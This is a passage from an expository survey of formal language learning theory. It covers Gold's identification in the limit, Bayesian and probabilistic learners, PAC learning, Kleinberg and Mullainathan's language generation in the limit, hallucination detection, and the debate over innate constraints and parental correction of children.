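A learner can identify the whole class if it knows that, under L∞, the string of k *a*s appears with probability 2⁻ᵏ. After n examples, it guesses L∞ if the longest string so far has at least ½ log₂ n *a*s. Otherwise it guesses the finite language whose longest string is the longest one seen. If the target is L₈, the learner settles on L₈ once n has passed 65,536 and the string of eight *a*s has appeared. If the target is L∞, the probability of a wrong guess at step n is at most e^(−√n). The sum of these probabilities over all n is finite, so with probability one the learner makes only finitely many wrong guesses.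 Texts that defeat this learner, such as the waiting teacher's, still exist, but their total probability is zero.

The same learner fails if long strings are much rarer than it assumes, because it then keeps returning to finite languages. It needs a lower bound on how often strings should appear. If a string should appear about once in 1,000 draws and has not appeared in 100,000, its absence is almost as informative as a negative label. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, turned this into a general method. Their learner identifies any family of recursive languages with probability one, provided it has a list of the languages and a procedure that computes a lower bound on the probability of any given string in each language. Rossmanith (1999), in *Learning from Random Text*, notes that all recursively enumerable sets become identifiable if the random process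 is fixed in advance.

### Horning's Bayesian learner

James Horning, one of Feldman's co-authors, developed the idea for grammars in his doctoral thesis at Stanford. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, considered probabilistic context-free grammars, which attach a probability to each choice their rules allow. Such a grammar gives every string a probability, so a learner can apply Bayes' theorem to a sample S:

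P(G | S) is proportional to P(G) × P(S | G).

Here P(G) is the probability of grammar G before any examples arrive, which is usually higher for simpler grammars. P(S | G) is the product of the probabilities G assigns to the strings in the sample. A grammar for a larger language has to spread its probability over more strings, which generally leaves less for each string in the sample. A grammar whose language is too large can therefore become less probable with each example, even though no example contradicts it.

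Horning illustrates this with ten strings that all have an even number of *a*s, including *b*, *aa*, *baba* and *bbaba*. One candidate grammar generates every nonempty string of *a*s and *b*s, and a second, more complex one generates only those with an even number of *a*s. Horning's scheme gives them initial probabilities of 2⁻¹⁵ and 2⁻²³, so the first starts out 256 times as probable as the second. But each symbol in the sample multiplies the first grammar's score by 1/4 and the second's by 1/3. The sample has 32 symbols, so the second grammar gains on the first by a factor of (4/3)³², almost 10,000, and ends up about 40 times as probable.

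The learner goes through the grammars roughly in order of decreasing initial probability and keeps the one with the best score, P(G) × P(S | G). It can stop once every remaining grammar has an initial probability below that score, because P(S | G) is never more than 1. Horning proved that the learner's chance of guessing anything but the best grammar is below any given ε > 0 once the sample is large enough. The best grammar is the one with the highest initial probability among those that give strings the same probabilities as the source.

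The proof measures how much a rival grammar G overlaps with the true grammar G\*:

R = Σ √(P(x | G) × P(x | G\*)), summed over all strings x.

R is 1 if the two grammars give every string the same probability, and less than 1 otherwise. After k examples, the chance that the rival has the higher score is at most √(P(G)/P(G\*)) × Rᵏ, which shrinks to zero when R is less than 1. For the two grammars above, with the "even" grammar as the true one, R is about 0.68. After 50 strings, the chance that the universal grammar has the higher score is less than one in ten million. Because there are infinitely many rivals, Horning first sets aside a group whose combined initial probability is too small to matter, leaving only finitely many to compare.

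This is a weaker kind of success than Gold's, because the theorem shows that late errors are improbable but not that they eventually stop. The theorem also assumes independent draws, unambiguous grammars and known rule probabilities. The initial probabilities matter less, because if the right grammar's probability is not zero, a poor choice only delays learning.

The computation is heavy. Horning counted between several hundred and a few thousand grammars no more complex than the "even" grammar, and only about 20 of them could generate the ten strings. For grammars two or three times as complex, the count rises to a million or a billion.

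### When the learner does not know the distribution

In 1988 Angluin studied random examples with a much weaker assumption about their source. Her model, also used in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), only requires the distribution to give positive probability to every string in the target language and zero to all others. The learner must succeed with probability one for every such distribution. Mehrotra and colleagues report that the classes identifiable in this model are exactly those identifiable from every text, namely those that satisfy the tell-tale condition, so randomness alone does not make more classes identifiable.

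It is easy to see that random sampling cannot make things worse, because with probability one every string of the target eventually appears, and the sample is then an ordinary text. To see why it does not help with the growing chain, take any learner that can identify L₁, L₂, L₃, … from random examples, and build a distribution for L∞ as follows:

1. If every draw is *a*, then after some number of draws, n₁, the learner guesses L₁ with probability at least 0.9.
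2. Give *aa* a positive probability so small that it is unlikely to appear in the first n₁ draws. The learner has to be able to learn L₂ from this distribution too, so after some larger number of draws, n₂, it guesses L₂ with probability at least 0.9.
3. Give *aaa* a probability so small that it is unlikely to appear in the first n₂ draws, and continue in the same way.

The final distribution gives every string of *a*s a positive probability, so its target is L∞. But if the added probabilities are small enough, they delay new strings as the waiting teacher did, and the learner still guesses a finite language with probability at least 0.8 after n₁ draws, after n₂ draws, and so on. The probability that it settles on L∞ is therefore less than one.

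*Another look at indirect negative evidence* (Clark and Lappin, 2009) explains the difference by separating two steps. Suppose a learner has heard "I am" and "he is" before an adjective thousands of times, but never "he am". The learner first infers that "he am" sentences are improbable, and then that they are ungrammatical. Independent sampling justifies the first step but not the second, because a grammatical sentence can be extremely rare. If every grammatical sentence had a probability of at least one in a million, the language could have no more than a million sentences.

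The learner needs a link between probability and grammaticality that holds whichever distribution is chosen. Clark and Lappin require, at a minimum, that no two languages share a possible distribution. They then argue for lower bounds on the probabilities of grammatical strings, which would let the learner answer some membership queries for itself, with a small chance of error. They also allow for ungrammatical sentences in the input, so the learner can no longer treat a string as grammatical just because its probability is above zero.

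### Ideal learning by simplicity

Successive sentences in a conversation are not independent draws. In *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi (2007) drop the assumption of independence. They assume only that some computer program, supplied with random coin flips, produces the whole stream of language. This assumption covers both Gold's rule-generated texts and Horning's random ones.

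Their learner predicts each new symbol by considering every program that could have produced the symbols so far. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter explanations count for more. Let μ(x) be the true probability that the stream begins with x, λ(x) the probability that the learner gives it, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the true source. One way to produce x is to start with that program, which random coin flips do with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and then let it run. Hence

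λ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

However long the stream, the learner's probability for it is never lower than the truth by more than this fixed factor. Persistent errors of prediction would make the gap grow without limit, so their total must be finite. Ray Solomonoff proved the exact bound in 1978. If s_j is the expected squared error in the predicted probability of the jth symbol, then

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

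For a source with a program of 1,000 bits, the total is at most 347. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to it, so the learner can expect no more than about 35,000 errors of that size, even in an endless stream.

Chater and Vitányi use this to prove a similar result about overgeneralization. If the input contains only grammatical sentences, the expected total probability that the learner gives to ungrammatical next words is finite, with a bound proportional to K(μ). The average overgeneralization per word therefore falls to zero as the input grows.

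This does not contradict Gold's theorem, because the learner never has to identify the language exactly. It can disagree with its teachers forever about whether a sentence ten billion words long is grammatical, with almost no effect on its score. Chater and Vitányi argue that this is closer than exact identification to what speakers achieve, since any two speakers probably disagree about infinitely many sentences.

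The learner is "ideal" in the sense that no program can compute λ. A real learner can search for short programs that explain the data, but it cannot in general know whether a shorter one exists. Chater and Vitányi leave open whether learners that approximate λ this way would learn nearly as well or hardly at all. The theorem limits the total error but does not determine when the errors occur, so it does not show how much data a learner needs for any particular rule of grammar.

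### Approximately right by a deadline

Leslie Valiant's 1984 criterion, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, requires the learner to succeed after a fixed number of examples, which depends on a chosen error ε and failure probability δ. After that many independent draws from a distribution, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, have a guess with an error of at most ε. The error is the probability that the guess misclassifies a new example from the same distribution. The same number of examples must be enough for every target in the class and every distribution. The examples normally come with labels that show whether they belong to the target.

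PAC learning can succeed where identification from text fails, and the reverse is also true. The class containing L₁, L₂, L₃, … and L∞ cannot be identified from text, but it is easy to learn approximately, even from positive examples alone. The learner guesses the finite language whose longest string is the longest seen so far. This guess contains no strings outside the target, and about 460 examples are enough to make its error at most 1 percent with probability 99 percent. If the target is L∞ and the strings longer than eight *a*s have a total probability of one in a million, the learner will probably guess L₈. That guess is wrong under Gold's criterion, but its error is only one in a million.

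The class of all finite languages is the reverse case. A learner can identify any finite language from text by guessing the set of examples seen so far, but the class is not PAC learnable, even from labeled examples. However a finite set of strings is labeled as members and non-members, some finite language fits the labels, so knowing the labels of some strings doesn't help a learner predict the others. Such a class has infinite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, and no fixed number of examples is enough to learn it. Chater and Vitányi note that almost every interesting class of languages has infinite VC dimension.

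Without labels, PAC learning also needs a different measure of error. Clark and Lappin point out that if the test examples all come from the target language, a learner that always guesses "all strings" has zero error. One standard remedy is to require the guess to be a subset of the target language, but Clark and Lappin reject this as a model of children, who do overgeneralize.

### How fast the chance of error falls

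Kalavasis and colleagues study a criterion between Gold's and Valiant's. The learner must identify the target exactly, and they analyze how fast its chance of error falls as the number of examples, n, grows. An exponential rate means the chance of error is at most C × e^(−cn), where the constants C and c may depend on the distribution.

Suppose the target is the even numbers, and the learner guesses the multiples of 6 until it sees some other number. If even numbers that are not multiples of 6 have probability p, the learner's chance of error after n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one half, that chance is below one in a million after 20 examples. If p is one in a million, it is still 99.9 percent after 1,000. The chance of error falls exponentially in both cases, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

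*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) summarizes the general result. If a class of languages satisfies the tell-tale condition, a learner can make its chance of error fall exponentially as it sees more examples, at least if it can check which candidate languages contain which. If the class does not satisfy the condition, no learner's chance of error falls to zero for every distribution.

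### When no candidate is correct

All these results assume that the target is one of the candidates. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju drop this assumption and let the examples come from any distribution. The learner now looks for the candidate that a new example is least likely to fall outside. They measure how much worse the learner's guess is, on average, than the best the candidates allow.

For any countable class, this excess error can fall almost exponentially, for example as e^(−n/log n), if some candidate achieves the best possible coverage. There may be no such candidate. If the class consists of L₁, L₂, L₃, … without L∞, and the source produces strings of every length, each language covers more than the one before, so none is best. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju construct a class in which, for any learner, some source without a best candidate makes the excess error fall arbitrarily slowly.

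The almost exponential rate holds even for classes that violate the tell-tale condition, but only because this measure ignores overgeneralization. If one candidate contains all strings, the learner can always guess it and cover the source perfectly. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore also study a stricter goal, under which no smaller candidate may cover the source equally well. Suppose a source produces multiples of 6 in 95 percent of draws and odd numbers in the rest. The even numbers and the multiples of 6 miss the same 5 percent, but only the multiples of 6 meet the stricter goal.

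A learner can achieve this goal at an almost exponential rate if at least one of the best candidates has a tell-tale set made up entirely of strings that the source can produce. It is not enough for every candidate to have a tell-tale set, because the source may be unable to produce some of the strings in it. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju give a class in which every candidate has a tell-tale set, but any deterministic learner that succeeds on every source meeting the first condition must fail on some source that does not, where its chance of error keeps returning to nearly one half.

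## Producing valid sentences without identifying the language

Every learner described so far has to name a language. Producing sentences of the language is a far easier task. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan defined this task in 2024 in *Language Generation in the Limit* and proved that a single method succeeds for every countable class of infinite languages, meaning every class whose members can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃, …. The infinite regular languages form such a class, and so do the infinite context-free languages. The method receives only a text, and the teacher may still present the examples in the worst possible order.

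At each step t, the generator has seen a finite set of examples, Sₜ, and it outputs one string, aₜ. It generates from the target language K in the limit if, from some step onwards,

aₜ belongs to K but not to Sₜ.

The generator receives no feedback on whether its outputs are valid. The languages must be infinite because a generator for a finite language would run out of new strings.

### Strings that all the candidates share

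Suppose the candidates are all the infinite arithmetic progressions of integers that either run upwards from a starting point or run in both directions. No learner can identify this class, because the progressions with step 1 that start at 0, −1, −2 and so on form a growing chain, and their union, the set of all integers, is also a candidate. But a generator given 5 and 8 can safely output 11, then 14, then 17, because every progression that contains 5 and 8 also contains these numbers.

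This generator outputs only strings that belong to every remaining candidate. For a finite class, it always succeeds after a fixed number of different examples. Some groups of candidates may have only finitely many strings in common. Let m be the size of the largest such finite overlap. After m + 1 different examples, the remaining candidates must share infinitely many strings, and the generator can output those forever. No fixed number of examples is enough for identification, even when the only candidates are the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 6.

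In an infinite class, the remaining candidates may share no new strings. For example, suppose each candidate is one of the earlier upward progressions plus any finite set of extra numbers. If the examples so far are 5, 8 and 11, all three may be extras, and the progression may start at a million. The generator therefore has to output numbers that might be wrong. It can take the two largest examples so far, i < j, and output j + (j − i). Only finitely many numbers are extras, so from some step onwards the two largest examples both belong to the progression, and so does the output.

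### Why the first consistent language is a bad choice

That trick depends on the class. A more general method is to pick the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples and output a new string from it. This is identification by enumeration with an extra step, and it can get stuck in the same way on a candidate that is too large. If the generator stays with the set of all positive whole numbers when the target is the multiples of 3, it can keep producing invalid numbers such as 1, 2 and 4 forever.

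Smaller candidates are safer because if two candidates fit the examples and one lies inside the other, any string from the smaller one belongs to both. The generator can't simply look for the smallest candidate that fits, because an infinite class may have an endless shrinking chain of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by comparing each candidate only with the ones before it on the list.

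### The last critical language

A candidate language is critical at step t if it contains every example so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them. At step t, the generator finds the last critical language among the first t candidates and outputs its smallest string that is neither an example nor an earlier output.

Suppose the list is as follows, and the target is L₃:

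- L₁: all positive whole numbers
- L₂: the multiples of 2
- L₃: the multiples of 3
- L₄: the multiples of 6
- L₅: the multiples of 3 except 3 itself

If the text begins 12, 24, 6, 18, 9, 3, the generator behaves like this.

| Step | Example | Candidates that fit, out of those considered | Last critical candidate | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | L₁ | L₁ | 1 | No |
| 2 | 24 | L₁, L₂ | L₂ | 2 | No |
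| 3 | 6 | L₁, L₂, L₃ | L₂ | 4 | No |
| 4 | 18 | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄ | L₄ | 30 | Yes |
| 5 | 9 | L₁, L₃, L₅ | L₅ | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | L₁, L₃ | L₃ | 21 | Yes |

At step 3 the target fits the examples but is not critical, because it does not lie inside L₂. The 9 at step 5 rules out L₂, so the target becomes critical. The generator then picks L₅, which is not the target, but the output is valid because L₅ lies inside the target.

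The same thing happens for any list. Suppose the target is at position z. Each of the finitely many candidates before it either contains the whole target or lacks some string of it, and a candidate that lacks a string is ruled out once that string appears in the text. From then on, the target lies inside every earlier candidate that still fits, so it is critical permanently. Once t has also reached z, the last critical candidate is either the target or a later one, which can be critical only if it lies inside the target. Every output from this point on is therefore valid.

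The generator never identifies which candidate is the target, and on an infinite list it may keep switching to smaller and smaller languages forever. A learner in Gold's model would fail if it did this. The generator succeeds because it can produce an invalid string only when its chosen language contains strings outside the target, and eventually it chooses only languages contained in the target.

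No program can decide in general whether one infinite language lies inside another, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's computable algorithm only tests whether particular strings belong to particular candidates. It compares the candidates on the first m possible strings, picks the last one that looks critical, and raises m until that candidate contains a new string. Raising m can reveal that a candidate only seemed to lie inside the others, and the algorithm then falls back to an earlier one. It can fall back at most t − 1 times at step t, so it always produces an output. Once the target is critical, it passes the comparison for every m, so the proof still works.

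### How little a valid generator may produce

Retreating to smaller languages can make the algorithm miss almost all of the target language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Lᵢ contains the numbers from 1 to i and every number from 2ⁱ upwards, so L₁ is the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose L₁ is the target and the teacher presents 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. At step t, only L₁ and Lₜ among the first t candidates fit the examples. The algorithm picks Lₜ and produces its smallest new number, 2ᵗ. Its outputs are therefore 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, reaching 1,048,576 at step 20, and it never produces numbers such as 3, 5 or 6.

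All these outputs are valid, so the definition counts this as success. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out that the definition would also accept a generator of English that outputs "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. Machine-learning researchers call such a narrowing of a model's range "mode collapse" and a fluent but false output a "hallucination". Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a generator has to risk either mode collapse or hallucination to avoid the other.

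### Covering the whole language

The answer depends on how much of the language the generator has to cover. Under the strictest requirement, the generator produces a set of strings after each example instead of a single string. From some point on, this set must contain every unseen string of the target language and no invalid ones.

Kalavasis and colleagues studied this demand when the examples are drawn at random. They proved that, for any class that violates Angluin's tell-tale condition, no generator can meet the demand if a program can decide whether any given string is among the generator's possible outputs. If such a generator did meet it, a learner could use the generator to test whether strings belong to the target language, and so identify the target. Models that build a text one word or word-piece at a time allow a program to decide this. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently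 examined a similar demand in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* and found a class for which no generator of any kind can meet it.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, then showed without the proviso that a generator can cover the target exactly if and only if the class satisfies Angluin's condition. The proof adapts the waiting teacher. If a language L has no tell-tale set, every finite set of its strings also lies in some smaller candidate. The teacher presents strings from one such candidate until the generator covers it exactly, then adds the next string of L and switches to another smaller candidate that contains everything shown so far. As before, the generator fails either on one of the smaller candidates or on L.

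The argument uses only one fact about exact coverage, that a generator can't have it for two different languages at once, so the argument also applies to any other property with this restriction. For example, whatever the measure of quality, a generator can be guaranteed to eventually score strictly better on the target than on every other candidate only if the class satisfies Angluin's condition.

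A generator that is allowed to miss finitely many strings of the target can succeed on more classes. One example is the class containing the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that lacks just one of them, which no learner can identify. The generator can offer all numbers except the smallest one it has not yet seen. If the target lacks 40, the generator eventually leaves out exactly 40. If the target is the full set, the generator always leaves out one valid number but never offers an invalid one. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that generating all but finitely many strings requires a weaker tell-tale condition, which lets a smaller candidate contain the tell-tale strings if it lacks only finitely many strings of the larger one.

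Even when a generator may miss finitely many strings, it cannot succeed on the class of regular languages, because this class includes the sets of strings with at most n *a*s followed by *b*s, and each of these sets lacks infinitely many strings in their union. The relaxation also helps only if the generator can keep changing forever. In the example, if the target is the full set, the omitted number keeps changing as the text presents numbers it had not yet shown. If the generator's set of possible outputs must eventually stop changing, as the parameters of a finished model do, then missing finitely many strings is no easier than missing none, and both require Angluin's full condition.

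### Covering a share of the language

A generator can also miss infinitely many strings and still cover much of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, put all possible strings in a fixed order and measure what share of the target's first n strings the generator ever produces. If O is the set of its outputs and K[n] contains the first n strings of the target, the lower density is

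lim inf |O ∩ K[n]| / n, as n grows without limit.

The lower limit matters because the share may rise and fall as n grows, and the lower limit measures how low it keeps falling. The generator that outputs only powers of two has a lower density of zero.

No generator can guarantee more than one half, even if it knows the target, because the teacher can keep presenting the first string that neither of them has used and so take at least half of every initial stretch. Kleinberg and Wei found a generator that guarantees at least one eighth for every countable class. Later that year, in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised the guarantee to one half, the maximum possible.

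Cai and colleagues achieve this with a small change to the original algorithm. The original considers one more candidate at every step, so it jumps to ever sparser languages in the example with powers of two. The new algorithm keeps its current choice for a long time before it considers more candidates, and the wait doubles each time the choice changes. During the wait, it outputs the smallest unused strings from the language it has chosen. When an example refutes that choice, it falls back to an earlier one.

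The teacher can get ahead of the generator only by presenting a string outside the generator's current choice. Before each such string appears, the generator has had time to produce a great many smaller ones. After an initial phase, at most log₂ n of the first n strings can be of this kind, or 19 of the first million. For each remaining string that the teacher presents first, the generator has already produced a smaller one, so the two end up with about half each.

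The limit of one half arises because the generator and the teacher take turns. If the generator produces nine outputs for every example, the same method covers 90 percent. If the teacher must fix the order of the examples in advance, a generator that makes random choices can cover an expected share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, and no generator can guarantee more.

The teacher does not have to present the whole language. If the examples come from an infinite part of the target with lower density α, Kleinberg and Wei's later algorithm covers at least α/2 of the target. It can't always do this by picking one candidate. Suppose each candidate lacks one number, the target lacks an odd number, and the teacher presents only even numbers. The algorithm can't tell from these examples which odd number is missing, so any candidate it picks may contain that number. Instead, it uses the strings that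 several candidates have in common, leaving out more and more of the doubtful numbers.

Generating with density thus does not require Angluin's condition, but the obstacle to identification still appears in the generator's internal guesses. Kleinberg and Wei describe a generator that names a language at each step, eventually names only languages inside the target, and names the target infinitely often. But for some classes, any generator that eventually names only languages inside the target must keep naming ones that cover arbitrarily small shares of it, so its guesses never settle on the target.

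A generator that covers half of the target overall may also leave large gaps. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) required the generator to cover a minimum share of every sufficiently long stretch of the target. The best share that can be guaranteed then depends on the class of languages and can be any value from zero to one half, but a single generator can achieve it for every target in the class. No single generator is sure to exist if the strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions, as they are when language models represent texts by lists of numbers. Doing as well as possible on one target may then require doing worse on another, so the generator's designer has to choose which targets matter more.

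### Checking whether a generator is valid

A valid generator exists for every countable class, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone can check whether a given generator is valid. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a fixed set G of possible outputs, and the target K as the set of all correct statements. A detector sees a text for K and can check whether any given string belongs to G. At each step it answers whether G is a subset of K. It succeeds if, for every K in the class, every text for K and every G, its answers are correct from some point on.

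Such a detector exists if and only if the class is identifiable from text. For example, in the class of sets that lack at most one positive whole number, a G that contains every number is valid when the target is the full set and invalid when the target lacks 40. A detector would have to tell these cases apart for every possible missing number, and the waiting teacher prevents this.

One half of the proof shows how to build a hallucination detector from a learner. At step t, the detector checks the first t possible strings and reports a hallucination if any of them belongs to G but not to the learner's current guess. Once the learner has settled on the target language and the search has reached the first invalid string in G, if there is one, the detector's answer stays correct.

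The other half turns a detector into a learner:

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard any that lack one of the examples.
2. Treat each remaining candidate as if it were a model's set of outputs, and run a copy of the detector on it.
3. Guess the first candidate in which the detector reports no hallucinations.

The text eventually rules out every earlier candidate that lacks a string of the target. Every other earlier candidate contains the whole target plus extra strings, which the detector eventually flags as hallucinations. The target passes both tests from some point on, so the learner settles on it.

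With labelled negative examples, detection becomes possible for every class. The detector reports a hallucination when G contains a string labelled as incorrect. Every incorrect string is eventually labelled, so the detector eventually catches any G that contains one, and it never raises a false alarm. It does not use the list of candidates. Kalavasis and colleagues found that negative examples also remove the conflict over coverage, so that for every countable class a generator can eventually produce every unseen string of the target and nothing else.

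Karbasi and colleagues take their result as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback, which includes judgments that an answer is wrong. The support is qualitative, since the proof assumes that every incorrect string eventually receives a label, while human raters see a tiny fraction of what a model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a reliable detector needs.

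### What the model leaves out

The theory treats every string as either valid or invalid, although many real statements are vague or disputed. It also assumes that the target language is among the candidates and that the generator can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. In the basic theorem, the generator does not respond to a user. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend the theorem to prompts, which are beginnings of strings that the generator must complete. Their proof requires every candidate to contain arbitrarily long completions of each prompt, so it does not cover prompts that make sense in only some of the candidate languages.

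Unlike a text in Gold's sense, real training data contain errors. Mehrotra and colleagues show that generation remains possible for every countable class if the share of invalid examples shrinks to zero, even if their number is infinite. However, if there are infinitely many invalid examples, no matter how rare, positive density cannot be guaranteed for every countable class. It can be guaranteed again if the teacher has to present the examples roughly in a standard order, such as from simple to complex, and the share of errors still shrinks to zero.

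*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) also allows errors in the output, letting the generator keep producing invalid strings at a fixed rate. Every increase in the permitted rate lets generators handle more collections of languages. Any collection that requires a positive rate must be uncountable, since the original theorem already covers every countable one.

The generators described so far remember every example, which a trained model does not. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) considers a generator that sees only the current example and outputs an infinite set of strings. It can still succeed on every countable class if no example repeats infinitely often. But with five candidate languages, it can guarantee to reach at most one sixth of the target again and again. Remembering the most recent thousand examples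 does not improve this worst case, because the teacher can fill the gap between two informative examples with uninformative ones. Storing one example that the generator chooses raises the guaranteed share to one third, and storing three allows full coverage.

The theorem also does not involve probabilities. It shows that valid generation is possible in principle without the statistical regularities of text, which designers of language models rely on heavily. Kleinberg and Mullainathan do not suggest that designers should stop using these regularities, and their result does not explain how any particular model generates valid sentences.

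Finally, success in the limit allows any finite number of errors, so a generator that produces invalid strings for its first trillion steps can still satisfy the definition. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, review how many different examples are enough when the class is finite. For regular languages, the known bound grows doubly exponentially. With ten automata of ten states each over a two-letter alphabet, it is 2 to the power of ten billion, a number with about three billion digits. For context-free languages, no program can compute a bound. Given any program that halts after t steps, one can write two context-free grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings. A generator may need more than that many examples before it can reliably produce valid strings, so a program that computed a bound could be used to solve the halting problem.

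## From Gold's theorem to innate knowledge: the argument and its premises

A generator can produce valid sentences forever without being able to recognize an invalid one. Speakers of a language can do both, and they notice at once that "don't giggle me" is wrong. Identification is therefore closer than generation to what children achieve, yet Gold's theorem seems to put it out of their reach. Gold saw the conflict. The 1967 paper concludes that anyone who accepts identification in the limit as a model of learning must also accept at least one of three suggestions about children:

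- The class of possible human languages is much smaller than the standard classes of grammars. Even if English has a context-sensitive grammar, many context-sensitive languages may be ones that no community could speak. In particular, if the class includes infinite languages, it cannot include every finite one.
- Children do receive negative examples, because adults correct them in some way that researchers have not recognized.
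- Something restricts the texts that children hear, such as the order of the sentences. A child could then treat the absence of a string as a negative example.

Many linguists and philosophers took up the first suggestion and added that the restriction must be inborn. Johnson reconstructs their argument as follows:

1. If nothing constrains language learning, then either children have negative data or natural languages are unlearnable.
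2. If there are such constraints, they are innate.
3. Children have no negative data.
4. Natural languages are learnable.
5. So there are innate constraints on language learning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument omits Gold's suggestion about restricted texts. Johnson mentions only the exception for texts generated by a primitive recursive rule, and sets it aside because it has no interesting psychological interpretation. In *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, Clark and Lappin (2011) give a version that concludes, more specifically, that children's learning procedures have strong biases specific to language. One premise of this version is that no general-purpose algorithm could learn a natural language from what children hear. They report that the linguist Kenneth Wexler apparently relied on Gold's results to support this premise in 1999.

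### What the theorem is about

Gold's theorem supports only the claim that an unconstrained learner needs negative data, and even here people have often misdescribed it. Whether a class of languages is identifiable depends on how its languages overlap, so no single language can be unlearnable in Gold's sense. In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), Terrence Deacon instead attributed the difficulty to the complexity of grammar, whose buried layers of structure multiply the rules a learner has to test. But the class of L₁, L₂, L₃, … and L∞ is unidentifiable even though its strings of *a*s have no buried layers. The philosopher Jesse Prinz blamed the number of possible grammars, but in some infinite classes a learner can identify any language from a single example.

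Others take the theorem to describe one particular learner, although the proofs also cover biased learners and the examples a learner receives can include context. The LibreTexts chapter *Underdetermination and Innateness* states that Gold always studied the same algorithm and varied the grammars. The psychologists Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff played down the result, arguing that Gold's learner was unbiased and heard sentences without context.

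The theorem may not apply to human languages at all. Scholz (2004), in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, notes that the theorem conflicts with the facts about children only if the class of natural languages is superfinite. Taken literally, that condition is almost certainly false, because no known human language is finite. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, observes that an English speaker can always lengthen a sentence by putting "he insists that" in front of it. But a class of infinite languages can also be unidentifiable if it contains an endless sequence of languages, each larger than and containing the last, together with their union. Nobody has shown whether the class of human languages has this structure.

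### Sets of sentences and grammars in the mind

In 1986, Chomsky objected to results that Daniel Osherson, Michael Stob and Scott Weinstein had proved in Gold's framework. The results concern sets of sentences, but Chomsky thinks linguistics should study the state of a speaker's mind or brain that makes those sentences possible. The framework also ignores how a grammar builds its sentences. For example, one grammar may add two *a*s to the end of a string at each step, giving *aaaa* the structure [[aa]aa]. Another may add one *a* to each side, giving [a[aa]a]. Both produce exactly the strings with an even number of *a*s, so a learner that chooses the wrong one still counts as successful.

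Johnson replies that the learner's output can be read as a state of the brain, so that the function φ describes which mental grammar a child ends up with after hearing certain sentences. Requiring the learner to find structures as well does not make its task easier. A learner that hears plain strings and must find the right structures also has to find the right set of strings. A learner that cannot find the set of strings therefore cannot find the structures.

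Johnson suggests that the examples could instead include the structure. This answers Chomsky's complaint, but it changes which classes are learnable. With the brackets included, a learner can distinguish the two grammars from a single example such as [[aa]aa]. The results on computational traces show that enough information about how a string was processed can make every class in Chomsky's hierarchy identifiable. So if children can work out some of a sentence's structure from its meaning, an unidentifiable class of string sets may correspond to an identifiable class of grammars.

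### Do parents correct their children?

Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon published the classic study of correction in 1970, using transcripts of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents at home. They compared the sentences that parents approved, for instance with "That's right", with those they rejected, and found that approval depended on whether the sentence was true. When Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother agreed. When another of the children said in a well-formed sentence that Walt Disney was on television on Tuesday, the parent objected because the programme was on another day. Brown and Hanlon also found no difference in how well parents understood well-formed and badly formed sentences.

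Explicit correction may not help much when it does occur. In an exchange that the psychologist David McNeill reported in 1966, a child said "Nobody don't like me", and the mother responded with the correct sentence. After eight rounds, the child said "Nobody don't likes me".

In the 1980s, several studies found subtler differences. Some parents were more likely to repeat or rephrase a sentence if it contained an error, but they also repeated or rephrased many correct ones. In 1993 the psychologist Gary Marcus called such signals "noisy feedback" and argued that children could not rely on them. Suppose that a parent repeats 20 percent of ungrammatical sentences and 12 percent of grammatical ones. A child would have to say the same sentence more than 400 times to classify it as grammatical or ungrammatical with only a 1 percent chance of error either way. Marcus calculated that, even with the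 clearest signals then reported, a child would have to say a sentence more than 85 times.

Marcus also objected that no kind of feedback reached all children, at all ages, for all types of error, and that some of the reported differences might be artefacts of how researchers had classified the replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so the child's sentences they repeat word for word are nearly always grammatical too. Parents would therefore repeat grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones even if they did not tend to correct their children.

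In 2003, Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark looked for a more informative kind of reply. They studied recordings of five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French, and identified where adults reformulated what the children had said. For example, a child may say "I falled" and an adult may check by asking "You fell?" Adults reformulated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated correct ones. The rates were similar for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and syntax, and higher with younger children. The children often took up the new form in their next turn, or protested if the adult had misunderstood them.

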